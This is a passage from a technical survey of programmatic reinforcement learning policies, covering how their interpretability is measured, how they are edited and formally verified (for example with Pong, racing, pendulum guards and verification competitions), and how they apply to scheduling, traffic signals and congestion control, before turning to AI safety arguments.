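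These measures can compare how much arithmetic two policies require, but they don't capture what the arithmetic means. Renaming "Ball.y" to "b" would leave a program's running time unchanged and make the file smaller, so by these measures the program would be at least as interpretable as before. Loops are another problem. The staircase program for Karel is five lines long, but without its loop it would grow with every stair. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more work before it can handle such loops.

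### Explaining a program to another model

Bashir and colleagues tried to measure understanding more directly, with language models in place of people. In their method, called LINT:

1. One copy of GPT-4 reads a program and explains it in ordinary language.
2. Another copy checks that the explanation avoids programming jargon.
3. A third copy writes a new program from the explanation alone, five times.
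4. The score is how closely the best of the five behaves like the original.

They first used ten C programs for familiar problems, such as sorting and finding prime numbers. GPT-4 reconstructed all ten from their explanations. Ten other programs for the same problems had won a contest for unreadable code, and GPT-4 reconstructed none of them.

They then tested 20 policies for the strategy game MicroRTS. A search had produced these policies in a small language. To make the policies harder to read, they added lines that don't affect behaviour. The table shows how often the reconstruction matched the original. Its last column compares each original with another policy picked at random from the same 20.

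| | Original program | 10 useless lines added | 23 useless lines added | Random other policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 73.3% |
| Same match result | 84.0% | 70.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% |

The scores fell with more useless code, as the researchers predicted. With 23 extra lines, the explanation helped no more than picking a policy at random from the set. Such code does appear in real policies, including the Flappy Bird controller in the section on language models.

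An explanation that scores high captures most of what a program does, but it can still miss how the program works. In one MicroRTS policy, a nested loop gives priority to training workers. GPT-4's reconstruction lacked that loop, yet it behaved the same in the tests because the player couldn't do anything else with its resources early in the game.

The score also depends on the model's background knowledge. Bashir and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may understand strategy games better than a beginner does, or may do badly with an unfamiliar language. A stronger model would probably give the same programs higher scores without making them any easier for people to read. The researchers still regard user studies as the gold standard.

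### Asking people

Kohler and colleagues' 2024 paper has the clearest attempt at such a study. They showed 19 machine learning practitioners four Pong policies, each from a different method. One consisted of long polynomial equations, while the one from INTERPRETER was a short Python program. The participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on how well they could see which inputs mattered, follow how the policy used them, trust it and correct it. INTERPRETER's policy got the highest ratings.

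This is weak evidence of understanding. The instructions told participants that they didn't have to read the policies carefully, only to grasp the principle of each. Nobody had to predict an action or find a fault, so the ratings measure how readable the policies looked. The form also asked for participants' names, which may have made them more polite. Kohler and colleagues call the study limited and suggest including people outside machine learning.

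A better test would be to show people a game state and ask what the agent will do, or to put a fault in the program and measure how long they take to find it. Mayer and colleagues did count mistakes in their data extraction study, described earlier, but fewer than half of the participants used the program view.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

The best case for readable policies is a fault that researchers found by reading a Pong agent's policy. In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is nearly always at the same height as the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) showed that an agent can learn to position its paddle by watching the opponent instead of the ball. Such an agent scores well in the normal game, so its scores don't reveal the problem.

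When researchers made the opponent invisible in Pong, a network could no longer even catch the ball. Importance maps, a common tool for inspecting networks, had not revealed this dependence on the opponent. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that influence a decision, but they don't show how the network uses them. The network's maps had looked sensible, because a good player might well look at both paddles and the ball.

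Their own agents, called SCoBots, work in stages that people can inspect. They start with a list of objects, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree. This let the researchers see that the agent relied on the opponent. To fix this, they removed the distance between the two paddles from the list of relations and retrained the agent.

INTERPRETER's Pong program has the same fault, and it is short enough to print here in slightly simplified form:

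```
if Player.y − Ball.y <= −0.59:
    if Ball.x <= −0.61: RIGHT
    elif Player.y − Ball.y <= −0.81: LEFT
    else: stay
elif Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Enemy.y <= 0.25: LEFT
    else: RIGHT
elif Ball.x − Ball.y > −0.20 and Player.y − Ball.y > −0.43: RIGHT
else: stay
```

A reader can find "Enemy.y" in the program in seconds. Kohler and colleagues replaced it with "Ball.y" without retraining. The edited program played the normal game as well as before, and it no longer played worse in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

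In Pong, LEFT moves the paddle down and RIGHT moves it up, and y increases downwards. The line with "Enemy.y" therefore moves the paddle down when the opponent is high and up when the opponent is low. The reason isn't obvious from the code. The edit keeps this rule, so a person can find and fix a fault in a program without fully understanding how the program plays.

### Editing a policy

Kohler and colleagues also edited a program for Seaquest, in which a submarine is supposed to rescue divers. The game's reward comes from shooting enemies, so the learned policy rarely brought divers to the surface. At the top of the program, the researchers added one rule that sends the submarine up when a diver's position is greater than zero. The submarine then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

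This edit corrects a mistake in the reward that more training on the same reward would not fix. But because the rule comes first, it overrides every rule about sharks and enemy submarines whenever its condition holds. The 98.5% result shows that the intended behaviour appeared, but it does not show that the change was safe in other respects.

Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh (2018), in *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis*, proposed a cycle in which people or software repair a program and a network then learns from it. They tested both steps on CartPole, the pole-balancing task mentioned earlier. They started with a bad decision tree and edited it by hand, for example to make the cart move in the direction the pole is leaning. Then they trained a network to copy each tree and briefly trained it further with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table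 shows average rewards, out of a maximum of 200.

| Tree | Tree's reward | Network copy | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.28 | 10.64 | 38.65 |
| Partly repaired | 104 | 66 | 79.03 |
| Fully repaired | 200 | 185 | 176.8 |

The repairs gave the network a much better start, but they don't show that the program helped anyone discover what to repair. The researchers made the repairs themselves, and someone who already knows to move the cart under the pole could write a good policy from scratch. A fair test would take people who don't know the solution, give some of them the tree and others different information about the policy, and compare their repairs.

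### Names and numbers that mislead

Meaningful names make a program look familiar, which can hide calculations that make little sense. INTERPRETER can compare the difference between any two inputs with a threshold. Kohler and colleagues say these differences are easy to understand because they represent, for example, a distance along one axis. However, their Seaquest program also subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical position, which doesn't give a distance, and checks whether the result is above 1.24. This test presumably helped to reproduce the network's actions in the training data.

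Their farming example has the same problem. An expert's fertiliser rule applies 27, 35 and 54 units of nitrogen at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. INTERPRETER produced a program that matched the rule's actions in every case but is harder to understand, because it uses tests such as whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −39.5. The unit checks of Holtz and colleagues, described earlier, would have ruled out this subtraction, but not the one in Seaquest, where both quantities are positions.

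Action labels can be just as confusing. Delfosse and colleagues write that LEFT and RIGHT do nothing in Pong, but in the questionnaire for the 2024 user study, which Delfosse also worked on, LEFT and RIGHT mean DOWN and UP in one of the policies. Someone who relied on the first description would conclude that the Pong program above never moves its paddle.

Shortened listings can also mislead readers. Guo and colleagues print a simplified excerpt of their 59-line lunar lander program. In the excerpt, the lander fires its right engine at high altitude to correct a tilt in one direction. Near the ground, it fires the same engine whenever it is too far to the right, without checking the tilt, so it could tip over. Without the complete code, a reader can't tell whether this is a real fault or whether the full program handles it in the extra rules for special cases that the excerpt leaves out.

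### When a network is still in charge

We have assumed so far that the program controls the agent. A program that copies the oracle badly may then earn less reward, but its text still describes the policy exactly. Some researchers instead use a program to explain a network that continues to control the agent. Any difference between the program's behavior and the network's is then an error in the explanation.

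A program can agree with its network on most actions and still differ on important ones. If the two pick the same action 99% of the time, they differ about ten times in an episode of 1,000 steps, and some of those differences may come just before a crash. A program that earns more reward than its network isn't a faithful copy either, because it must act differently somewhere. Some of INTERPRETER's programs with only 16 nodes did better on simple control tasks than their oracles, the policies they were trained to imitate. Such programs are useful for control, but they can mislead a reader who wants to know what the network does.

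The CartPole experiment had the same problem in reverse. The fully repaired tree scored 200, but the network trained to copy it scored 185, and 176.8 after further training. By then, the tree that people had read and repaired no longer described the policy in use.

Agreement in ordinary play can't show which input a network relies on. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are 99.9% correlated. A program that uses one will nearly always choose the same action as a program that uses the other, so both can look like good copies of the same network. If the search happened to pick the program that uses "Ball.y", readers would see a sensible policy even though the network relied on the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues could tell which input the network used because they changed the game and tested the network itself.

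## What can be proved about a programmatic policy?

People can misread a program, and tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, called the specification, for every input in a stated range. Researchers have proved that programs that drive cars, play Pong and balance poles meet specifications.

Some specifications concern the policy alone. To prove that the accelerator output never exceeds 53, for example, a verifier needs only the program and the range of its inputs. Others concern the policy acting in its environment, and proofs of these are usually more valuable and much harder. To prove that the car never leaves the track, a verifier also needs equations for how the car responds to the pedal and the wheel.

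A common tool for both is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. It takes a formula with unknowns and either finds values that make it true or shows that there are none. To prove a property, an engineer gives the solver the program, the range of inputs and the opposite of the property. If no values fit, the property holds for every input in the range. If some do, they form a counterexample, an input for which the policy fails. Testing can't replace this even for the acceleration program, because its five engine-speed readings, at a thousand possible values each, have 10¹⁵ combinations.

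### The two proofs for the racing program

Verma and colleagues proved limits on the output of their acceleration program and a limit on how suddenly the output can change. The program is simple enough to check both by hand. Collecting its terms gives

output = 4.02 × target − 52.77 × latest + 48.78 × previous − 0.01 × (sum of the three readings before those)

where the target is 0.44 when the car is centred and 0.40 otherwise, and every engine-speed reading is between 0 and 1.

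The output is highest when the target is 0.44, the previous reading is 1 and all the others are 0. This gives 1.77 + 48.78 = 50.55. It is lowest when the target is 0.40, the previous reading is 0 and all the others are 1, which gives 1.61 − 52.77 − 0.03 = −51.19.

The published limits, −54.53 and 53.03, are correct but looser than necessary, probably because Verma and colleagues calculated them for the program in the 2018 proceedings. With that program's sign error corrected, the same arithmetic gives −54.52 and 53.02.

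They call these limits "not very useful" in TORCS because of the clipping described earlier. A neural policy can also have such limits without a proof. For example, if its last unit is a sigmoid function, its output is always between 0 and 1.

The other property is about smoothness. If the recent changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, ignoring their signs, the output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. Subtracting one step's output from the next gives

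change in output = 4.02 × change in target − 52.77 × c₁ + 48.78 × c₂ − 0.01 × (c₃ + c₄ + c₅)

where c₁ is the latest change in engine speed, c₂ the one before it, and so on. The worst case puts the whole 0.006 into c₁, because that has the largest multiplier. This changes the output by 52.77 × 0.006 = 0.3166. If the car also crosses the edge of the centre band, the target changes by 0.04, which adds 0.1608. The total is 0.4774, so the published limit holds.

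The guarantee is weak, though. Suppose the car is centred and the engine speed has been steady at 0.32, which gives a pedal setting of 0.48. If the engine speed rises by just under 0.006 as the car leaves the centre band, the pedal drops to about 0.005. The driver has almost fully released the accelerator in one step, and the property still holds. When the engine speed changes by more than this, the property doesn't limit the pedal at all.

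Verma and colleagues proved similar properties for steering. The steering output stays within ±101.08, though the simulator only accepts values from −1 to +1. The output also changes by less than 0.11 when the track position is nearly steady. None of these proofs involves the car's motion.

### Decision trees that are easy to check

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proved properties of policies in their environments. Their method, VIPER, copies a neural oracle into a decision tree. Like the racing search, it keeps adding situations that the learner gets into, but it also takes account of how much each situation matters:

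1. Let the current policy play several games, starting with the oracle itself.
2. Record what the oracle would do in every state, and add these pairs to the data.
3. Draw a new sample from the data, in which each state s appears with probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a).
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample, and return to step 1.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

V(s) is the oracle's estimate of the reward from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is its estimate after taking action a there. The difference in step 3 is therefore the estimated reward lost by taking the worst action. In Pong, the weight is near zero when the ball is far away, because the choice of move hardly matters, and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

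This keeps the trees small. On Atari Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, while ordinary DAgger needed 7,967. Smaller trees are faster to verify.

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they checked only the policy. For each of five game states, they calculated how far the inputs could move before the decision tree chose a different action, which took under 3 seconds per state. Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds to do the same for a neural policy in four of the states, and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Its answers were also less precise. These calculations show that small measurement errors don't change the tree's action in those five states, but the action could still be wrong.

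They then wrote their own toy version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, so that they had exact equations. The specification was that the player never misses the ball. A game can last forever, so the proof uses induction. A ball that starts anywhere in the upper half of the screen must return to the upper half within 40 steps. If this holds for every such start, it holds again after each return, so checking 40 steps covers a game of any length.

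The tree had only 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but the SMT solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues could fix this by adding one node at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under 5 seconds that the player never misses. The original network handled this ball correctly, but the researchers had no way to tell whether it would miss others.

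Verification found a fault in the tree despite its perfect test scores, and the tree was simple enough for people to fix the fault and check the result.

The cart-pole proofs are more limited. A tree with one test was enough to keep the pole up while the cart moved right, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten steps of a 200-step episode. The proof also uses a linear approximation in place of the real equations of motion.

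Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, which means that the cart and pole settle at the goal instead of just staying within limits. The tree and the network both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, so the researchers trained another tree on a standard controller from control theory. To prove that this tree was stable, they looked for a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else and always decreasing. They found one in 3.9 seconds. It guarantees that the system settles if all four of its measurements start within 0.03 of the goal, again for an approximation of the true equations.

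### A verified program as a guard

A proof about a program doesn't apply to the network that the program imitates, since the two can act differently. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) still makes the proof useful by combining the two. The network normally chooses the actions, but the verified program takes over when the network is about to do something dangerous.

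Their main example is a pendulum that must stay upright. It starts within 20° of vertical, turning at up to 20° per second, and the specification forbids either value from reaching 90. A search guided by the network produced this program:

```
return −12.05*angle − 5.87*angular_velocity
```

To prove that the program is safe, the method looks for a function E of the pendulum's state s that meets three conditions:

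- E(s) > 0 in every unsafe state;
- E(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state;
- E(next state) ≤ E(s) whenever the program chooses the action.

E starts at zero or below and can never increase, so it never becomes positive. E is positive in every unsafe state, so the pendulum can't reach any of them. The states with E ≤ 0 form an invariant, like the loop invariants in the section on few examples. Here E can be a degree-four polynomial in two variables, so the solver has to find only 15 coefficients.

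If the solver finds no suitable E, the method tries again with a smaller range of starting states. It then looks for more programs to cover the remaining states and joins all the programs with "if" statements.

The guard works as follows at every step:

1. The network proposes an action.
2. The guard uses the equations of motion to predict the next state.
3. If the next state is inside the invariant, the network's action goes ahead.
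4. Otherwise the program chooses the action, which is certain to keep the pendulum inside.

The program doesn't have to be good at the task, since the network chooses nearly all the actions. The network can be any size, because the guard checks only the actions the network proposes.

Zhu and colleagues then tightened the limits from 90 to 30 without retraining the network. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the unguarded pendulum entered the forbidden region 41 times. With a new guard it never did, and the guard overrode 414 of the 5 million decisions, or about one in 12,000. Across their control tasks, the guards added at most a few percent to the running time. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) continues this work with another search driven by counterexamples.

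A guard added after training can't prevent accidents during training, when the agent tries out actions to see what happens. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced REVEL to prevent them. REVEL follows a cycle much like PROPEL's, except that every program in the cycle is verified and the mixture of program and network has to stay safe while it trains. It never has to verify a network, which would be too slow to do repeatedly during training. Anderson and colleagues report that exploration remained safe in many scenarios where Constrained Policy Optimization, which trains networks under safety limits, broke the limits.

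### Can verifiers now handle the networks themselves?

In 2018, Verma and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no verifier could handle their racing network in a reasonable time. Researchers had tested the verifier Reluplex on networks at most 300 nodes wide, while the racing network had three layers of 600 nodes each. This comparison is now out of date.

Many current verifiers start with a known range for each input and use simple arithmetic to compute a range for each unit in the network, layer by layer, up to the output. These ranges can become far too wide. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. Better methods track how each unit depends on the inputs. If the output range is still too wide to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

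An annual competition compares these tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list seven ranked tools, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen. A tool called α,β-CROWN won both years. The 2026 competition set 3,618 problems, on networks of very different sizes:

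| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a neural controller | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Image classification, fully connected networks | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 and 3,072 |
| Image classification, VGG16 | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

The organisers set these networks as problems, and tools can run out of time on them. Still, the racing network, with 720,000 weights in its main layers, is no longer unusually large.

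The difficulty of a proof depends on the range of inputs it covers as well as the size of the network. Many of the image problems concern one picture and small changes to its pixels, and some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel. The racing proofs cover every reading in the sensors' range. A proof that covers all inputs of a racing network with 29 sensors could be much harder than one about a single picture, even if the racing network is far smaller.

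The verifiers can make mistakes too. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple check for a claimed proof. A language model wrote most of vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, over two months.

Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. An input very close to the limit can therefore pass or fail depending on how the software evaluates the network. Rounding can also affect a proof about a program if the solver treats the program's numbers as exact.

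### Networks in a closed loop

Another competition tests neural controllers together with the systems they control, which is closer to the kind of test a policy needs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 problem sets. The tools calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach, then check whether that region stays within the safe limits. One of the tools, CORA, tried 23 cases. It proved that the system meets its specification in 14, found a violation in 7 and could not settle 2. The table shows some of its results.

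| Task for the neural controller | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car for 5 seconds | proved | 3 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to the right height | proved | 33 s |
| Steer a robot round an obstacle, ordinary training | proved | 412 s |
| Steer a robot round an obstacle, robust training | proved | 2 s |
| Balance a pole on a cart | proved for fewer starting states | 227 s |
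| Keep a spacecraft within a speed limit while docking | not settled | 95 s |

The cart-pole result uses nonlinear equations of motion and covers 500 control steps (10 seconds), while the 2018 proof about a decision tree used a linear approximation and covered ten steps. But CORA's proof required reducing the range of each of the four starting measurements to 40% of its original size, which leaves under 3% of the original set of starting states.

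The two obstacle controllers have the same architecture, but the robust one was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster. So designers can make a network easier to verify through training, much as they can make a policy easier to verify by choosing a small program language. These controllers are still small. The braking controller has five layers of 20 units, and CORA failed on the spacecraft, whose controller has two layers of 256 units.

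Researchers can therefore prove properties of networks too, so programs have a smaller advantage here than the 2018 papers suggest. The toy Pong example still shows a practical benefit of programs, since the researchers could trace a counterexample to one bad decision and correct it. A counterexample for a network shows where it fails, but usually not which weights to change.

Language models write policies ranging from the Pong controller, which is easy to check, to planning programs that might be harder to verify than a small neural network. Verifying a policy with open-ended loops would first require an invariant for each loop.

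### What the proofs don't cover

A proof about a policy in its environment holds only for the equations that describe the environment. In one ARCH-COMP problem, neural networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proves that the advice prevents a near collision if the pilot always chooses the middle of the recommended accelerations. CORA finds a violation with the same networks if the pilot chooses the worst of those accelerations.

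The pendulum guard has a similar weakness, because it needs the right equations to predict the next state. Zhu and colleagues allow for disturbances such as a gust of wind, as long as these stay within known bounds. They propose estimating the bounds by fitting a normal distribution to observations. But a normal distribution has no largest value, so a gust could still exceed any bound taken from it, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

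Faulty sensors cause problems even when the equations are right. Suppose the racing car's engine speed is steady at 0.40 and the sensor wrongly reads 0 for one step. The program reacts as if the engine had suddenly slowed down, and its output jumps to about 21, which the simulator clips to full gas. This output is well inside the proved limits, so the proof is still correct even though the car accelerates for no reason. To rule this out, the specification would have to include the ways a sensor can fail.

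Writing a good specification is difficult in itself, because a requirement that sounds reasonable can rule out correct play. For example, a verifier checking that a Pong player never moves away from the ball would reject the controller that scored +18. Suppose the paddle is at y = 100 and the ball is slightly above it, at 98, and falling by 2 pixels per step. The controller aims at 108 and moves down, away from the ball, which is the right move because the ball is about to pass the paddle's height.

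A specification can also be too easy to meet. A parked car never leaves the track, so proving that a policy keeps the car on the track doesn't show that the policy can drive. None of the properties that Verma and colleagues proved requires the car to stay on the track, so a car could satisfy all of them and still drive into a wall.

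## How far does the approach reach beyond small control tasks?

Programmatic policies have also done well in factory scheduling, traffic control and computer networking, mostly in simulation. The inputs in these areas are already a few meaningful numbers, such as how many machines are free or how many cars are waiting. Tasks that start from camera images or ordinary language are much harder to capture in a short program.

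### Factory schedules

In job-shop scheduling, each job is a fixed sequence of operations on particular machines, and each machine handles one operation at a time. The goal is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often choose the next job with a simple rule, such as picking the job with the shortest next operation or the most work remaining.

ProRL, a scheduling system by Hu and colleagues, learns when to switch between five such rules. It searches without an oracle by making random changes to a program's structure, fitting the constants with Bayesian optimisation and keeping the best result. The table shows how much longer its schedules took than the best known ones on a standard set of problems. An episode is one complete schedule.

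| Jobs × machines | Best of the five rules | Network that picks rules | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | Best neural scheduler | Conventional solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.02% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 11.9% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

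The two main benchmarks contain 16 groups of problems. After 100 episodes, or about 50 seconds of training, ProRL beat the best single rule and the rule-picking network in all 16. But the best of the neural schedulers that build or improve a schedule directly beat the fully trained ProRL in 13 groups, and the conventional solver beat it in 15.

ProRL also trains a new program for every problem. A program that has practised one set of jobs 10,000 times may have found a good schedule for those jobs without learning a good general policy. The rule-picking network had the same amount of practice, so comparing the two is fair. However, Hu and colleagues say that neural schedulers can generalise well to unseen problems, and their benchmark tables don't show whether a ProRL program can. They report no trial in a factory.

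### Traffic signals

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *π-Light*, learned programs that decide which traffic light turns green next. The designers fixed the outer part of the program. It gives each path from an incoming lane to an outgoing lane a priority v, adds up the priorities of the paths that each signal setting would open, and picks the setting with the highest total. The search only had to find the part that computes v. For one junction in Hangzhou, it found this:

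```
v += vehicles waiting on the incoming lane
v += vehicles within 150 m on the incoming lane
if vehicles on the outgoing lane > 12:
    v −= vehicles on the outgoing lane
```

A car waiting near the junction counts twice, once in each of the first two lines, while a car still approaching counts once. So five waiting cars and three approaching ones, all within 150 metres, give a priority of 13. The priority stays at 13 if the outgoing lane holds 12 cars, but drops to 0 if it holds 13.

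The next table shows average travel times in seconds when Gu and colleagues used policies from this junction in other cities. MaxPressure is a handwritten rule that favours lanes with many more cars coming in than going out.

| City | Program from Hangzhou | Best network from Hangzhou | Best network trained in the city | MaxPressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan | 278 | 404 | 295 | 340 |
| Los Angeles | 478 | 739 | 490 | 588 |
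| Manhattan | 209 | 893 | 196 | 316 |
| Atlanta | 240 | 328 | 248 | 261 |

In three of the four cities, the program from Hangzhou beat the best network trained on local traffic, although the difference in Los Angeles is smaller than the variation between runs. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the program's small size. The fixed outer part probably helped too, since they based it on MaxPressure, which beat every transferred network without any training. A network that computes only v inside the same outer part might also transfer well. As with the Karel experiments, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the program from that of the design around it.

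These programs are small enough for very cheap hardware. In *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one type of network with programs that needed 47 bytes of constants on average instead of 5,476, and 80 arithmetic operations per decision instead of 183,676. They calculated these figures without running the programs on a device at a junction. Both traffic studies used a simulator called CityFlow. *GPLight+* (2025) notes that many junctions around the world still use the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, which relies on a predetermined cycle plan.

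### Congestion control

A computer sending data over a network has to decide how fast to send without observing congestion directly. If it sends too fast, the network drops data. *ProCC* applies programmatic reinforcement learning to this problem. *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control* (2022) trains a neural policy and then converts it into symbolic rules.

*Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (2022) comes closest to a deployment. The researchers converted a neural policy into a program made of decision trees, which was about 500 times faster, and ran it on network cards in a live cluster. They converted it for speed, because a network card must act within microseconds, and the program's readability played little part. To explain the policy, they studied its outputs in different conditions instead of reading the trees. They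 found, for example, that it sends faster when the network is underused and slows down sharply when congestion begins.

### When the input is an image

A factory database can provide the number of free machines, but a camera provides only brightness values. A 640 × 480 colour image has 921,600 of them, and nobody knows how to write a short, readable program that turns them into "pedestrian ahead". Researchers therefore usually use a neural network to convert the image into named quantities that the program can use.

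The robot system of Zandonati and colleagues, described earlier, is a current example, since its Python program works on objects that a vision-language model has recognised. Someone reading the program can see that it puts every utensil in a pot, but the model determines which objects count as utensils. If the model fails to recognise a ladle, the program will run as written and leave the ladle on the table, an error that can't be found by reading the program.

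A program can also magnify small errors in its inputs. The Pong controller that scored +18 aims at the ball's height plus five times its vertical speed. Suppose the software calculates speed from the last two frames and places the ball 2 pixels too low in the newer one. The speed is then off by 2 pixels per frame, so the controller aims 12 pixels too low. In the next frame, the position is right but the speed is off by the same amount in the other direction, so the controller aims 10 pixels too high. Both errors exceed the controller's tolerance of 4 pixels, so the paddle may move one way and then the other.

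The traffic program has a similar weakness. If a detector counts 12 cars on the outgoing lane when there are 13, the lane's priority rises by 13. A neural policy can also overreact to a bad reading, but a reader of the program can calculate the size of the overreaction in advance.

Training the network and the program together might reduce such errors, because the network can learn which details matter for the reward. But it can also change what the names in the program mean. If the policy gets more reward when a number called "distance to pedestrian" is slightly wrong, training may push that number away from the true distance, even though the program would still look the same.

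### Recovering a program from a network

Instead of searching for a program from scratch, researchers can train a network first and then try to extract the algorithm it has learned. Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a few numbers in memory. Their method, MIPS, works roughly as follows:

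1. Train a small network until it solves the task.
2. Find a way to translate the numbers in its memory into integers.
3. For each combination of memory and input, record the network's output and its next memory state.
4. Search for a short formula that reproduces this table, and write it as Python code.

Adding two binary numbers shows why this can work. A network that reads the digits from right to left only needs to store the carry, which is 0 or 1. There are four possible pairs of digits for each carry, so the table has eight rows. A short formula covers all eight: the output digit is 1 if an odd number of the two digits and the carry are 1, and the next carry is 1 if at least two of them are.

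MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 failed, so together they solved 43. MIPS doesn't depend on examples of human code, but it needs a network whose memory fits into a small table, and a large language model's memory does not.

Later work on large models has recovered pieces of algorithms rather than whole programs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while another computes its last digit. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

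Other researchers reconstruct a program from a system's behaviour without looking at its internals. Ferreira, Ware and colleagues (2024) did this for the 16 congestion control algorithms that come with Linux. Their tool, Abagnale, used recordings of network traffic and found simple expressions for only 9 of them, even though the algorithms were already programs.

Copying a neural policy's behaviour raises the question of what the copy is for. Xie and colleagues had a language model propose scoring formulas for traffic signals, then adjusted constants at each junction to match the network's choices. They tried three ways of selecting the best formulas, with these average results over 175 tasks:

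| Formulas selected for | Same choice as the network | Travel time compared with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the network | 68% | 14.1% longer |
| Short travel times | 55% | 12.8% shorter |
| Both | 64% | 7.6% shorter |

The results varied a lot between tasks, but the programs that copied the network most closely were on average the worst controllers. Selecting for agreement alone raised agreement by only four percentage points compared with selecting for both, and it made the traffic much slower. A program that makes a different choice about a third of the time is also a poor explanation of the network, so Xie and colleagues' programs are useful mainly as replacements for it.

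### The argument from AI safety

Some AI safety researchers hope that program-like systems will make advanced AI more trustworthy. A system that behaves well in every test might still cause harm in a situation that nobody tested. A learner that favours simple algorithms might keep behaving well in new situations, and people could check an explicit program before using it.

In April 2018, Rohin Shah expected that AI would need an inductive bias towards something like an algorithm or program to generalise well, and he saw the racing experiments of Verma and colleagues as some evidence for this. That evidence is weaker now because networks trained with a more cautious reward also finished new tracks.

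Large networks have also generalised well in many areas without a restricted language. This doesn't necessarily refute Shah, because he didn't say people had to supply the bias by hand. The networks that MIPS analysed had learned algorithms simple enough to write down, though nothing in their design required them to. If ordinary training already favours such solutions, Shah could be right about the bias and a DSL could still be unnecessary.

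The argument about checking doesn't require the policy itself to be a program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

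People need to be able to examine these components, but the AI could still be a large network. The verified guard on the pendulum, described in the section on proofs, is a tiny version of this arrangement.

The main doubt is whether anyone can write the world model and the specification for open-ended work. The pendulum's state consists of two numbers, and its equations fit on one line. For an assistant that answers someone's email, the world model would have to predict how people will react to a message, and the specification would have to define an unacceptable reaction. If either is wrong, the assistant can cause harm even when the proof is valid.

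A small language also depends on knowing in advance what matters for the task. The designers of the traffic language knew that vehicle counts matter, but nobody has a comparable list for "help with whatever the user asks". In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton objects more generally that methods with built-in human knowledge often help at first, but general methods that use more computation eventually overtake them. His argument counts against handmade languages more than against searching for programs, since search is one of the general methods he recommends.

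If a language model writes the policy in Python, nobody has to design a special language by hand. But this works best when the model can make the important decisions in advance. If an assistant must interpret each new email, its program will probably have to call a language model every time, so the hardest part of the policy will still be handled by a neural network.

### Reading a program and reading a model's reasoning

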